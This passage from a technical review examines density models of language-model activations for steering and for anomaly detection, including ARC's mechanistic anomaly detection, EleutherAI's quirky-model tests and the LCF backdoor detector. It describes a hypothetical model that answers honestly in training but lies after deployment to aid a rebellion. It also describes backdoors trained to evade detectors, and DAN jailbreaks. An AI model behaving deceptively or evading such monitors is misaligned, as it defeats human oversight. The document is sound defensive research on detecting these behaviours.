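The learned path ends closer to the intended answer on every task, but its outputs along the way are more natural only on the two tasks with few answers. The comparison also favours the learned path, because it replaces all 4,096 entries of the activation while the other two paths change only a 64-dimensional part. When Oozeer and colleagues restricted their encoders to the same 64 dimensions, the encoders did no better than a straight line in any of their tests on weekdays and months. A straight line through all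 4,096 dimensions would be a fairer baseline.

The spline did no better than the straight line here, unlike in the earlier study. Both steered this host model poorly on weekdays, reaching the intended day in only 29 per cent of cases, so the shape of the path could make little difference.

The learned surface measures how much the output changes, not where activations lie, so a path can be short and produce sensible probabilities yet pass through regions that activations from real text never reach.

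### Does matching the target preserve other abilities?

The best available comparison doesn't show that matching the target distribution more closely does less damage to the host's other abilities, as we would expect if unusual activations caused that damage. Rodríguez and colleagues measured accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, while steering. The losses were all small, but they were larger for the linear map, which matches the spread of each neuron, than for the mean shift. With the toxicity edit, accuracy on Gemma-2-2B fell by 1.8 points for the linear map and 1.5 for the mean shift. On Llama-3-8B it fell by 0.8 and 0.7. The truthfulness edit gave the same ordering, with losses of 0.5 to 1.6 points.

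There is less evidence for the other methods. *UniSteer* lists long answers, multi-turn conversations and multi-step reasoning as untested. AxBench checks whether FLAS's answers address the instruction, but not whether they are correct. The studies of fitted curves measure probabilities over a short list of answers. Oozeer and colleagues' method also replaces the whole activation with a point on a path between two averages, which discards anything specific to the prompt.

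Gupta and colleagues steer in a way that should lose less. They add the difference between two points on the curve to the current activation:

$$h' = h + s(u_{\text{new}}) - s(u_{\text{old}}).$$

In the web excerpts, the preceding text mostly shifted the activations for all seven days of the week together. Adding the difference between two points on the curve to an activation preserves that shift, while moving the activation to a fixed point on the curve would erase it.

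The effect of steering also depends on the choice of examples. If the truthful answers in the training data are shorter than the false ones, a map that perfectly matches the truthful answers' activations will make answers shorter as well as more truthful. A better optimal transport map can't fix this, because the data doesn't indicate which difference was intended. Collecting truthful and false answers to the same questions, with similar lengths and styles, would remove much of the problem but make the labelled data more expensive.

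## What makes an activation anomalous, and whether a density can score it

The remaining use of activation models is anomaly detection. A detector scores each of the host's activations and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. An activation model's density could serve as this score, since a low density means that an activation is improbable. But most people who want such a detector are worried about bad behaviour, which an improbable activation need not lead to.

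### Four meanings of "anomalous"

An activation can be anomalous in at least four senses, and it can have any one of these properties without the others.

| Meaning | Definition | Example with only this property |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | The host seldom produces activations like it | The host reads the name of a tiny village on a web page |
| Outside the training distribution | It comes from a source missing from the activation model's training data | A detector trained on web pages checks a company's emails, which consist of everyday phrases |
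| Produced by a different mechanism | The host arrives at its output in a different way from the one it uses on trusted examples | A story character screams from excitement, but in all the trusted examples characters scream from fear |
| Harmful | It leads to damaging behaviour | The host repeats a popular medical myth |

The village name appears in the training data, and the host processes it like any other name. The emails come from a new source, but their activations fall among the most common ones. Excited screams are common in fiction and harmless. The medical myth is also common on the web, and the host recalls it the same way it recalls true statements.

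A density measures only how rare an activation is relative to the text that produced the training activations. How well it detects the other three kinds of anomaly depends on how often those anomalies are also rare.

### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano and Mark Xu developed the idea of detecting unusual mechanisms at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research non-profit. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduces it with a thought experiment. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting a model to reveal what it has worked out internally.)

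Suppose a machine-learning system predicts what the security cameras in a vault will show over the next hour, and it predicts that the diamond stored there will stay in view. It may predict this because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will swap it for a fake or tamper with the cameras. The predicted images are the same in each case, so we can't tell which it is from the output.

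ARC's proposal starts from a set of situations in which the diamond definitely stayed in the vault. We look for an explanation, in terms of the predictor's weights, of why it predicts images of a diamond in these situations. The explanation might be that the cameras pick up light from an arrangement of atoms that doesn't change. For a new input, we then check whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction. If a thief swaps the diamond between two video frames, the images stay the same but the explanation fails, because the atoms did change.

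We can state the task more generally. Let $f(x)$ be some number computed from the model's output on input $x$, such as the predicted probability that the diamond stays visible. Let $D$ be the trusted set, and let $\mathbb E[f]$ be the average of $f$ over it. For a new input $x^*$, we want to know how much of the difference

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb E[f]$$

comes from the mechanisms that make $f$ vary within $D$, and how much comes from new ones.

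To judge whether an activation is anomalous, we need to choose a behaviour, explain it, and test whether the explanation holds for a particular input. A density isn't enough because it only measures how common an activation is. ARC points out that a model may process an outlier normally, or an ordinary input abnormally.

However, ARC doesn't yet have a satisfactory definition of "explanation", and thinks there's a good chance that finding explanations for large models will be impossible. Researchers therefore use substitutes. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* measures how far a small set of trusted examples can account for an output. Other researchers score activations directly, although Johnston and colleagues found that no detector they tried worked on all their models and tasks.

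### From bad behaviour to low density

The argument for detecting bad behaviour with an activation model has four premises:

1. Bad behaviour has unusual internal causes.
2. These causes show up in the activations that the detector checks.
3. The affected activations lie where the density of normal activations is low.
4. The activation model estimates the density well enough there.

One objection to the argument is that bad behaviour can be routine, as with the medical myth, or can have the same underlying cause as good behaviour. ARC considers a model whose goal is always to maximise the number of paperclips. During training it predicts videos accurately because this helps it survive, and after deployment it gives false answers to help a robot rebellion.

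ARC hopes the two cases still differ in what makes the answers vary. In training, the answers vary with the model's beliefs while its decision to be honest stays fixed, whereas after deployment they vary with its strategy. Even if this is right, the method can only detect departures from the trusted examples, so developers would need another way to find routine misbehaviour. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Xu, calls the link between mechanistic anomalies and bad behaviour a core problem for the approach.

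The detector may also check the wrong activations. GLP models the activation of a single token at a single layer, but an unusual cause may lie in a combination of tokens. In Liu and Chen's experiments, edits that worked through planted pathways often left activations close to real ones. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* adds that methods based on internal activations are vulnerable to obfuscation, meaning deliberate attempts to make the activations look normal.

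Checking more activations gives a detector more information, but it also produces more false alarms. Everything the later layers compute depends on the residual stream below them, so one layer's activations at every position contain all the information those layers use. If a detector wrongly flags one activation in 1,000, it will raise about two false alarms when checking one layer on an ordinary document of 2,000 tokens, and about 32 when checking all 16 layers of Llama 1B.

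The premise about low density is doubtful because an activation contains a great deal of information irrelevant to the bad behaviour. Suppose normal activations follow a standard Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions, and the cause of the bad behaviour shifts an activation by four standard deviations in one direction. A probe along that direction would have an AUROC of 0.998. Ranking activations by density would have an AUROC of only 0.55, because the density depends on the squared Mahalanobis distance, which adds up all 4,096 directions. The shift raises this distance by 16 on average, while the distance has a standard deviation of about 90 among normal activations. The shift would have to be nearly 15 standard deviations for the density ranking to reach an AUROC of 0.95.

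One remedy is to reduce the irrelevant variation. If we knew ten directions that included the right one and computed the distance using only those, the AUROC would be about 0.95 even for the smaller shift. A model conditioned on the task, $p(h \mid c)$, might also help, because differences between tasks would no longer add to the variation.

As for the last premise, the training data contains almost no examples from low-density regions, so training does little to correct the model's errors there. A detector can tolerate large errors as long as the estimated density stays below the threshold. Some evidence from images is encouraging. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandraus and colleagues, 2025) trained diffusion models with randomly varied settings on the internal representations of an image network. The models that fitted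 normal images better were also better at detecting unusual ones.

### The most probable point never occurs

A density can mislead a detector even when the estimate is perfect. For a standard Gaussian in $d = 4{,}096$ dimensions,

$$\log p(h) = -\tfrac12 \lVert h \rVert^2 - \tfrac d2 \log 2\pi.$$

The squared length $\lVert h \rVert^2$ is a sum of 4,096 squares that each average 1, so the length of a sample is close to $\sqrt{4096} = 64$ and almost always falls between 61 and 67. The density is highest at the origin, where the log-density is $\tfrac12 \times 64^2 = 2{,}048$ higher than at a typical sample. But no sample ever comes near the origin, because the volume within a distance $r$ of it grows like $r^{4096}$, which makes the region around it far too small.

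A detector that flags only low densities would therefore rate the origin, which is the average activation, as the most normal activation. This matters because researchers sometimes replace an activation with the average in ablation experiments.

One solution is to flag densities that are unusually high as well as those that are unusually low. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, describe this approach, which uses the *typical set*. For a single activation, the condition for being typical is

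$$\left| \log p(h) + H \right| \le \epsilon,$$

where the entropy $H$ is the average of $-\log p(h)$ over normal activations and $\epsilon$ sets the tolerance. In the Gaussian example, this amounts to checking whether $\lVert h \rVert^2$ is close to 4,096. The origin fails the test, as it should. But the vector $(64, 0, \dots, 0)$ passes, although its first entry is 64 standard deviations from the mean.

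A whole class of anomalies can also have higher density than normal activations. Suppose the anomalies follow a Gaussian with the same centre as the normal activations but half the standard deviation. Their lengths are close to 32, and their log-density under the distribution of normal activations is on average 1,536 higher than that of the normal activations themselves.

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, set out the general relationship. If $P$ is the distribution of normal data, $Q$ that of the anomalies, and the model fits $P$ perfectly, then

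$$\mathbb E_P[\log p] - \mathbb E_Q[\log p] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\Vert\, P) + H(Q) - H(P).$$

The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\Vert\, P)$ measures how much the anomalies differ from normal data and is never negative. But if the anomalies vary much less than normal data, the difference in entropy can outweigh this term. This could happen with repetitive text, whose activations may vary little.

In the best-known example, normalising flows trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, give higher densities to photographs of house numbers. The AUROC is below 0.1, so the flow nearly always ranks a house number as more normal than a CIFAR-10 image. Kim and Yoon corrected the ranking by adding more noise to test images that a separate network judged less similar to the normal ones. The method worked about as well when they discarded the image and gave the flow only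 the noise. They conclude that the likelihood ranking depends more on entropy than on content.

### Density depends on the coordinates

The ranking can also reverse when we describe the same data differently. Suppose normal values of a positive number $a$ have density $e^{-a}$. The density is 0.90 at $a = 0.1$ and 0.37 at $a = 1$, so 0.1 looks more normal. If we instead record $b = \log a$, which contains the same information, the change-of-variables formula gives $b$ a density of $a e^{-a}$. This is 0.09 for the first value and 0.37 for the second, so 1 now looks more normal. The ranking reverses because taking logarithms spreads out the small values, which lowers their density.

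Only nonlinear changes of coordinates can cause this problem, because a linear change, such as rotating activations or standardising their entries, changes every log-density by the same amount. For example, if we describe an activation by its length $r$ and its direction, the density in the Gaussian example gains a factor of $r^{4095}$, which moves its peak from the origin to a length of almost exactly 64.

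Le Lan and Dinh argue that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, an anomaly detector's output should not depend on the choice of coordinates. Density thresholds and typicality tests both violate this principle. Under mild conditions, an invertible map can turn any distribution into a uniform one, where every point has the same density and the typicality test flags nothing. Other maps can give every point any density we choose.

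Density can still be useful despite these results, but a density detector depends on an assumption about the anomalies. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that density is an optimal score if the anomalies are spread evenly over the chosen space. The best possible score is the likelihood ratio $q(h)/p(h)$, where $q$ is the density of the anomalies. If $q$ is constant, ranking activations from the highest ratio to the lowest is the same as ranking them from the lowest $p(h)$ to the highest. Nothing guarantees that anomalies are spread evenly in a language model's residual stream.

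### Scores from a diffusion model

Luo and colleagues proposed, by analogy with work on images, that a high diffusion loss could indicate an unusual activation, but they ran no detection experiment. The protein study showed that the loss responds to large artificial edits, but natural anomalies could be much subtler.

To score a single activation $h$, we choose a noise level $t$ and average GLP's loss over several draws of noise. We could instead reconstruct $h$ from the predicted velocity and measure the reconstruction error. This error is $t^2$ times the loss, so both scores rank activations the same way at any fixed noise level.

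The noise level $t$ determines what the score measures. At $t = 0$, an ideal GLP's error is just the random noise, so every activation has the same expected score. At $t = 1$, the score is $\lVert h \rVert^2/d$, which depends only on the activation's length. The score reflects more detailed structure only at intermediate noise levels.

Scoring activations by the loss has the same problem at the origin. In the standard Gaussian example, the best prediction at $t = 0.5$ is zero, so the expected loss is $1 + \lVert h \rVert^2/d$. A typical activation scores 2, while the origin scores 1 and so looks more normal than any real activation.

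A diffusion model can also give the likelihood through the integral given earlier, which combines the density of the noise vector $z_1$ that the flow reaches from $h$ with the divergence along the way. The divergence is the sum of the diagonal entries of the velocity's matrix of derivatives, $J$. Hutchinson's estimator avoids computing all $d$ entries by drawing a random vector $v$, for example with entries of $+1$ or $-1$, and using $v^\top J v$, whose average equals the divergence. Ding and colleagues used it to score 1,500 image representations a second on one consumer graphics card. But their network took only about 12 minutes to train, so scoring with GLP, which can take days to train, would probably be much slower.

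A likelihood ratio compares two models:

$$\log p_{\text{trusted}}(h) - \log p_{\text{background}}(h).$$

We could train one GLP on activations from a trusted set and another on activations from general web text, then score each activation by its density under the first divided by its density under the second. The score would be low for activations that are much more common in web text than in the trusted set. Changing coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio, so the ranking doesn't depend on the coordinates. But an activation unlike anything in either set would get a score based on two unreliable density estimates.

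To compute a typicality score, we estimate $H$ by averaging $-\log p(h)$ over held-out normal activations, then measure how far a new activation's $-\log p(h)$ is from this average. The same approach works with the diffusion loss if we flag unusually low values as well as unusually high ones.

### Evidence from image representations

The closest tests of these scores use the internal representations of image networks, which, like language model activations, are vectors that a trained network computes. Ding and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the representations of ImageNet photographs and tested whether low likelihood could identify images from four other collections.

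With representations from a vision transformer trained to classify images, the diffusion model had an average AUROC of 0.952, compared with 0.929 for the best existing method that needs no labels. When the diffusion model also used the network's predicted class, its AUROC rose to 0.964. This was only slightly better than the 0.960 scored by a much simpler detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which also used labels.

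The choice of image network mattered more than the choice of detector. Without labels, the diffusion model's AUROC was 0.932 with DINOv2 but 0.638 with MAE, although both networks were themselves trained without labels. With three convolutional networks, its AUROC was between 0.817 and 0.832, and a simple nearest-neighbour method did better on all three. Ding and colleagues nonetheless conclude that likelihood is a powerful score when the representations are good.

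Järve and colleagues got more mixed results with ResNet-18, a small convolutional network. They tested the exact likelihood, the likelihood of the noise vector $z_1$ alone, and a score based on diffusion loss. The diffusion score computes the loss under each of the network's five most likely classes and measures how clearly one class fits best. The table compares the AUROCs of these three scores with those of a Gaussian that ignores correlations and the best of six existing methods.

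| Normal images | Unusual images | Exact likelihood | Likelihood of $z_1$ | Diffusion loss | Gaussian | Best existing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Similar | 0.873 | 0.894 | 0.877 | 0.692 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-10 | Very different | 0.917 | 0.925 | 0.904 | 0.754 | 0.935 |
| CIFAR-100 | Similar | 0.762 | 0.759 | 0.795 | 0.705 | 0.811 |
| CIFAR-100 | Very different | 0.794 | 0.781 | 0.768 | 0.672 | 0.829 |
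| ImageNet-200 | Similar | 0.522 | 0.591 | 0.809 | 0.709 | 0.837 |
| ImageNet-200 | Very different | 0.638 | 0.711 | 0.857 | 0.772 | 0.939 |

The likelihood scores came close to the best existing method on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-200, the exact likelihood was close to guessing for similar images and worse than the Gaussian for both similar and dissimilar ones. Järve and colleagues suggest that their diffusion model was too small or poorly tuned for 200 classes. They conclude that representations are suitable for density-based detection, but call the ImageNet-200 results a clear underperformance.

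The score based on diffusion loss was the most stable of the three. But it uses class labels to compare losses, so its results may not carry over to GLP, which has no labels.

Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) provide some evidence on text in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* They used the likelihood from a normalising flow to detect anomalies in 47 tabular datasets and 10 datasets of image and text embeddings from pretrained networks. The flow had the highest average AUROC on the tabular data and beat six other neural detectors on nine of the ten embedding datasets. They found no case in which the flow ranked anomalies as more normal than normal data while most other methods succeeded.

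The flow beat the alternatives but still wasn't a good detector of unusual text, with an AUROC between about 0.50 and 0.76 on the text embeddings. Kim and colleagues say reversed rankings were rare partly because the data were low-dimensional. When they reduced images from 1,024 components to 30, the AUROC for separating CIFAR-100 from house numbers rose from 0.08 to 0.35. Activations have thousands of dimensions, but strong correlations may make the effective number much smaller, so it's hard to predict whether they would behave like high- or low-dimensional data.

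### Unusual inputs that are easy to denoise

A low denoising error doesn't always mean that an input is normal. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, showed that diffusion models can reconstruct unusual images as well as normal ones, or even better. For an ideal model of normal data, they split the difference in average reconstruction error between unusual and normal inputs into two parts:

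$$\Delta(t) = \big[V_{\text{unusual}}(t) - V_{\text{normal}}(t)\big] + M(t).$$

$V(t)$ is the error that would remain with an ideal denoiser for each kind of input. $M(t)$ is the extra error from using the denoiser for normal data on unusual inputs, and it is never negative. If the unusual inputs are much easier to denoise than normal ones, the part in brackets can be negative enough to outweigh $M(t)$.

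The earlier example with two clusters illustrates this. On the standardised horizontal coordinate, the clusters are centred at $-0.98$ and $0.98$, and an anomaly lies between them at 0. At $t = 0.9$, the noise is so strong that the ideal denoiser can hardly tell which cluster a point came from, so it predicts a value near 0. The average squared reconstruction error is about 0.01 for the anomaly and 0.99 for normal points, which makes the anomaly look far more normal than the normal points. At $t = 0.2$, the denoiser usually moves the anomaly towards one of the clusters, and the error is about 0.35 for the anomaly and 0.025 for normal points, so the ranking is correct. Javid and colleagues prove a similar result for data on two parallel sheets with anomalies halfway between them.

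Low noise levels don't always work, because unusual inputs can also be simpler than normal ones. For example, when the data follow a standard Gaussian, at every noise level above zero an ideal denoiser has a lower expected error at the origin than on typical samples.

Javid and colleagues therefore add a second signal, which measures how strongly an intermediate layer of the diffusion model responds to small changes in its input. In the two-sheet example, uncertainty about which sheet a point came from makes the denoiser especially sensitive in the direction between the sheets, even when the reconstruction error is low. Across 12 pairs of image collections, the combined score had an average AUROC of 0.897, compared with 0.838 for the best earlier method, 0.817 for a method based on reconstruction error and 0.584 for a diffusion model's likelihood.

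These experiments used diffusion models of whole images, not of a network's representations. The sensitivity measure needs only a trained diffusion model and a set of normal examples, so researchers could compute it from GLP's meta-neurons without retraining GLP. With the settings in *DUO*, it takes 197 runs of the diffusion model per input. That would be too slow to do routinely for every token, but feasible for activations that a faster detector had already flagged.

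## Anomaly detectors tested on language models

Most anomaly detectors tested on language models use far simpler densities than a diffusion model, and some use no density at all. The most relevant comparison comes from Johnston and colleagues, working with EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. They applied many detectors, including a normalising flow, to the same set of specially trained language models.

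### Alice, Bob and the quirky models

The experiments use "quirky" models, which learn to answer the same question in two ways, depending on which character the prompt names. They learn to answer correctly for Alice, but for Bob they learn to follow a faulty rule that gives the right answer to only some questions. One task asks whether the named character thinks that a city has more than a certain number of inhabitants.

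Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B separately on each of twelve tasks. Five involve arithmetic, and the others include judging sentiment, answering science questions (SciQ) and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (natural language inference, or NLI).

Alice's answers count as normal and Bob's as anomalous. A detector learns from a trusted set of only Alice prompts from the easiest quarter of the questions. It then has to distinguish Bob prompts from Alice prompts on the hardest quarter. This imitates a supervisor who can check a model's answers to easy questions but not hard ones.

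In an earlier version of the experiment, every normal prompt contained the name "Alice" and every anomalous one "Bob". Detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.95, but EleutherAI pointed out in a blog post that a detector could get a perfect score just by noticing the name. The researchers therefore made lists of 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted set uses four of the Alice-like names, and the test uses twelve others from each list, so a detector can't succeed by flagging every unfamiliar name. With the longer lists, Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations did worse or no better on every task except modular addition.

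### Results on the two hosts

The best detector uses a score called quantum entropy. It rescales the activations so that the trusted data has the same variance in every direction, then finds the direction in which the rescaled test data varies most. If the test data mixes Alice and Bob prompts, the direction that separates them should have extra variance. The score combines the Mahalanobis distance with the distance along this direction.

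This method needs a whole batch of test data, though not the labels, so it can't catch an anomaly the first time one occurs. (In a later blog post, EleutherAI gives a different account, in which the detector learned from easy examples of both characters. Either way, it had access to Bob's activations before the evaluation.)

The table gives its AUROC on each task, combining the scores from different layers.

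| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | not reported | 1.000 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 1.000 | 0.622 |
| Population of a city | 1.000 | 0.538 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.789 |
| NLI | 0.814 | 0.571 |
| SciQ | 0.637 | 0.386 |
| Average | 0.936 | 0.791 |

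Detectors that learned only from the trusted set did worse; their best average was 0.852 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama. SciQ was hard for every detector, probably because the correct answer was "true" for over 99 per cent of the easy questions and "false" for over 99 per cent of the hard ones.

The Llama average of 0.791 is hard to interpret because it includes tasks on which the host hadn't learned Bob's rule, so there was no anomaly to detect. Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded such tasks, and they list SciQ and hemisphere among Llama's failures, but the average covers all ten rows. Without those two tasks it would be 0.86. Also excluding NLI, which they elsewhere describe as a third failure, would raise it to 0.90.

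Llama did learn to answer differently for Bob on the population and sentiment tasks, but detection was close to chance on population and mediocre on sentiment. EleutherAI called the overall results discouraging because a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect. The group then gave the work a lower priority.

Some of the successes are also doubtful. Mistral didn't learn Bob's rule for modular addition, but the detector still separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly, so it must have been responding to something other than a change in behaviour, most likely the type of name. The same may be true of other tasks. Quantum entropy on Mistral did almost as well on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer (0.926) as on those where they differ (0.964). We would expect this from a detector that recognises a different mechanism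 behind an identical answer, as Christiano hoped, but also from one that recognises Bob-like names.

### Separation between the group averages

A simple measurement predicted most of the results. If $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the average activations on Alice and Bob prompts at some layer, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of both groups together, the separation is

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)}.$$

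$S$ measures the squared distance between the averages relative to the total variance. Using Mahalanobis distance, Johnston and colleagues found that detection was never good where $S$ was below 0.01 and rarely bad where it was above 0.1, except on SciQ. Separation was generally lower for Llama than for Mistral.

The standard Gaussian example from the previous section shows a similar pattern. With 4,096 dimensions, ranking by Mahalanobis distance gives an AUROC of about 0.62 when $S = 0.01$ and over 0.99 when $S = 0.1$. The detector works when the shift between the groups is large enough to stand out from irrelevant variation. We can't use $S$ to predict whether a detector will work on a new problem, because calculating it requires labelled anomalies.

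Different ways of scoring activations also tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks. The local outlier factor compares how densely packed the points are around an activation and around its neighbours. On Mistral, its results had a correlation of 0.97 with those of Mahalanobis distance. On Llama, the correlation was 0.99 for a method that counts the SAE entries that had never been active on trusted data.

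Detectors based on attribution patching were more independent. This technique estimates how much the model's answer would change if one replaced part of its activity, such as an attention head's output, with the average. On NLI with Mistral, the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.957 when applied to these estimated effects and 0.513 when applied to the activations themselves. The advantage didn't hold across tasks, but it suggests that an activation's effect on the output can reveal an anomaly that the activation's position doesn't.

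### A normalising flow as the detector

If activations have a complicated distribution, a flow should describe them better than a single Gaussian. EleutherAI already had flows trained on layers 23 and 29 of the base Llama 3.1 model, so it used these on the quirky models. The flow $f$ turns an activation $h$ into a vector $u = f(h)$, whose entries should follow independent Laplace distributions.

They tried two scores. One used the flow's density, with nothing fitted to the trusted set. The other was the Mahalanobis distance of $u$ from its mean on the trusted set, using the covariance from the same set. The table compares both with the Mahalanobis distance on Llama's raw activations.

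| Task | Raw activations, distance | Flow, density | Flow output, distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 0.489 | 0.999 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 0.426 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 0.882 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.964 | 0.497 | 0.965 |
| Squaring | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Hemisphere | 0.517 | 0.497 | 0.491 |
| Population | 0.491 | 0.472 | 0.475 |
| Sentiment | 0.541 | 0.565 | 0.553 |
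| NLI | 0.532 | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| SciQ | 0.365 | 0.457 | 0.340 |
| Average | 0.741 | 0.581 | 0.737 |

The flow's density did well on multiplication and squaring but was no better than guessing on addition and subtraction, where the simple distance was perfect. The distance on the flow's output matched the distance on raw activations almost exactly. EleutherAI found this somewhat surprising, since a flow should greatly change the distribution of activations.

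It isn't entirely clear what the density score measured. Johnston and colleagues describe it as the probability density of the activations according to the flow, whose logarithm is the log-density of $u$ plus the log-determinant of the flow's Jacobian, by the change-of-variables formula. EleutherAI's blog post describes only the first term, the density of the transformed activation. For a Laplace distribution, ranking by this term is the same as ranking by $\sum_i |u_i|$, which ignores how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space around $h$. The paper's label for the score, "Laplace density", fits the blog's description better. If that description is right, the experiment didn't test the flow's full density. The missing term might not have helped much, though. On image representations, Järve and colleagues found that including it changed the AUROC by less than 0.08, sometimes for the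 worse.

The choice of reference distribution is probably a bigger problem. The flow learned the distribution of the base model's activations, but the test activations came from fine-tuned models reading specially formatted prompts. EleutherAI suggests that the fine-tuning or the prompts shifted the activations away from that distribution. Alice and Bob prompts may then both have looked unusual, for reasons unrelated to the difference between them. Fitting a new mean and covariance to the trusted set would largely correct for such a shift, which may explain why the second score did so much better.

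### What this implies for diffusion models

A GLP trained on web text would have the same problem with its reference distribution. Luo and colleagues' GLP, trained on base Llama 8B, also worked for correcting steered activations in the instruction-tuned version. But a correction only has to make an activation more typical, while a detector has to distinguish two kinds of prompt whose difference may be smaller than the change caused by fine-tuning. The flow result therefore suggests that a diffusion-based detector should use the trusted set, for example by training on it or by comparing each new loss with the losses on trusted activations.

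The result is weaker evidence that a richer model adds nothing. On the arithmetic tasks, the Mahalanobis distance was already perfect or nearly perfect, so there was little or no room for improvement. Llama hadn't learned Bob's rule on three of the other five tasks. Only population and sentiment could have shown an advantage for the flow, and its output didn't improve detection on either. Two tasks on one host are too few to rule out an advantage elsewhere. Nobody trained a flow on the quirky models' own trusted activations, either.

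The result also doesn't show how well diffusion loss would work, because the loss at a given noise level isn't a density. Work on images gives further reasons for caution. Besides the reconstruction problem that Javid and colleagues found, *EigenScore* (2025) criticises likelihood and related diffusion scores as unreliable. It proposes instead using the covariance of the denoiser's predictions to measure how uncertain the denoiser is about the clean image.

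Luo and colleagues suggested using diffusion loss to detect anomalies, but there appears to be no published test of this on a text language model. The closest result is in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, where the loss rises when a protein language model's activations are steered. That study gives the average loss at each steering strength but no AUROC, and we can't calculate one without knowing how much the loss varies between individual activations.

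### Changes from one layer to the next

Several detectors from 2026 show what simpler densities can do when researchers fit them to suitable data. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, score the change in the residual stream between neighbouring layers, $\delta_\ell = h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell$, at the last token of the prompt. This is what attention and the MLP together add at that step. The method, LCF, learns from 200 clean prompts. That is far too few to estimate a full covariance matrix for thousands of entries, so it treats the entries as independent:

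$$s_\ell = \sqrt{\sum_i \left(\frac{\delta_{\ell,i} - \mu_{\ell,i}}{\sigma_{\ell,i}}\right)^2}.$$

This is a diagonal Mahalanobis distance, and it gives one number per layer, so 32 for Llama-3-8B. LCF standardises these numbers and computes a second Mahalanobis distance across the layers, with a full covariance matrix and Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. If the result exceeds a threshold, the system returns a safe fallback message before the model has written anything.

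LCF therefore consists of very simple density models, although it only scores activations and doesn't generate them. Its second step measures how far each $s_\ell$ is from its usual value in either direction, so it can flag a change that is unusually close to the average, which a plain density threshold would miss. The typicality test described in the previous section works in much the same way.

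Min and colleagues tested LCF on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model shows only when a prompt contains a trigger. They implanted backdoors in four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, using seven kinds of attack and two target behaviours for each model. With LCF, the average attack success rate was 0.9 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B, 0.7 per cent on Gemma-2-9B, 6.8 per cent on Qwen2.5-14B and 9.4 per cent on Llama-3-8B. The last two figures fall to 1.3 and 4.2 per cent without one backdoor on each model that LCF mostly missed. Min and colleagues excluded these two backdoors because the behaviour also appeared on clean prompts.

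LCF had a high false-alarm rate in the backdoor tests, blocking 12.5 to 15.7 per cent of clean prompts, although Min and colleagues had set the threshold for 10 per cent. Running it slowed the models by less than 0.1 per cent.

LCF also detected between 92 and 100 per cent of jailbreaks that ask the model to play an unrestricted character called DAN. However, it also flagged many harmful requests that contained no jailbreak, from 27 per cent on Llama to 92 per cent on Qwen2.5-14B. Min and colleagues take this as a sign that the larger model recognises harmful content, but LCF may have flagged the requests because they differed from the 200 clean prompts. LCF is sensitive to such differences, since clean examples from general instructions didn't work for email or programming tasks, which needed their own clean examples.

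GLP usually focuses on one middle layer, but in these results jailbreaks produced their strongest signals in early layers, instructions hidden in documents in middle layers, and backdoors mostly in middle or late layers. Min and colleagues also trained backdoors to avoid detection. A version of LCF that checked a single layer missed between 35 and 98.5 per cent of these attacks. The version that used all layers did better, but under the strongest training pressure one of three attacks still succeeded 76.5 per cent of the time.

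### A probabilistic circuit for hallucinations

PCNET, a detector for false statements, is closer to a full activation model. *Hallucination as an Anomaly* (Nielsen, Cunegatti and colleagues, 2026) builds it from a probabilistic circuit, a generative model that combines simple distributions in layers. Sum nodes take weighted averages of distributions, as a mixture of Gaussians does. Product nodes multiply distributions over separate sets of variables, which treats those sets as independent. This structure allows the density to be computed in one pass through the circuit.

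PCNET uses a small network to compress the language model's final-layer activation at the last token to 128 numbers. Its circuit models the density of those numbers rather than of the whole activation. A low density is supposed to indicate a hallucination.

The training makes this different from ordinary anomaly detection, because PCNET learns from labelled examples of both true and hallucinated answers. If $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the compressed activations for a true and a false answer, the loss for the pair is

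$$-\alpha \log p(z^+) + (1-\alpha)\max\big(0,\ \gamma + \log p(z^-) - \log p(z^+)\big).$$

The first term raises the density of true answers, as in any generative model. The second lowers the density of false answers until it is a margin $\gamma$ below that of true answers. The compression network is trained on the same loss, so it can also move true and false answers apart. PCNET is therefore partly a generative model and partly a classifier.

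Its score isn't strictly a density, either, because the circuit multiplies the log-density of each of the 128 numbers by a learned factor between 0 and 1. This raises the density to a power, after which it generally no longer adds up to 1. The score can still rank activations, but Nielsen and colleagues' term for it, "exact" likelihood, is too strong.

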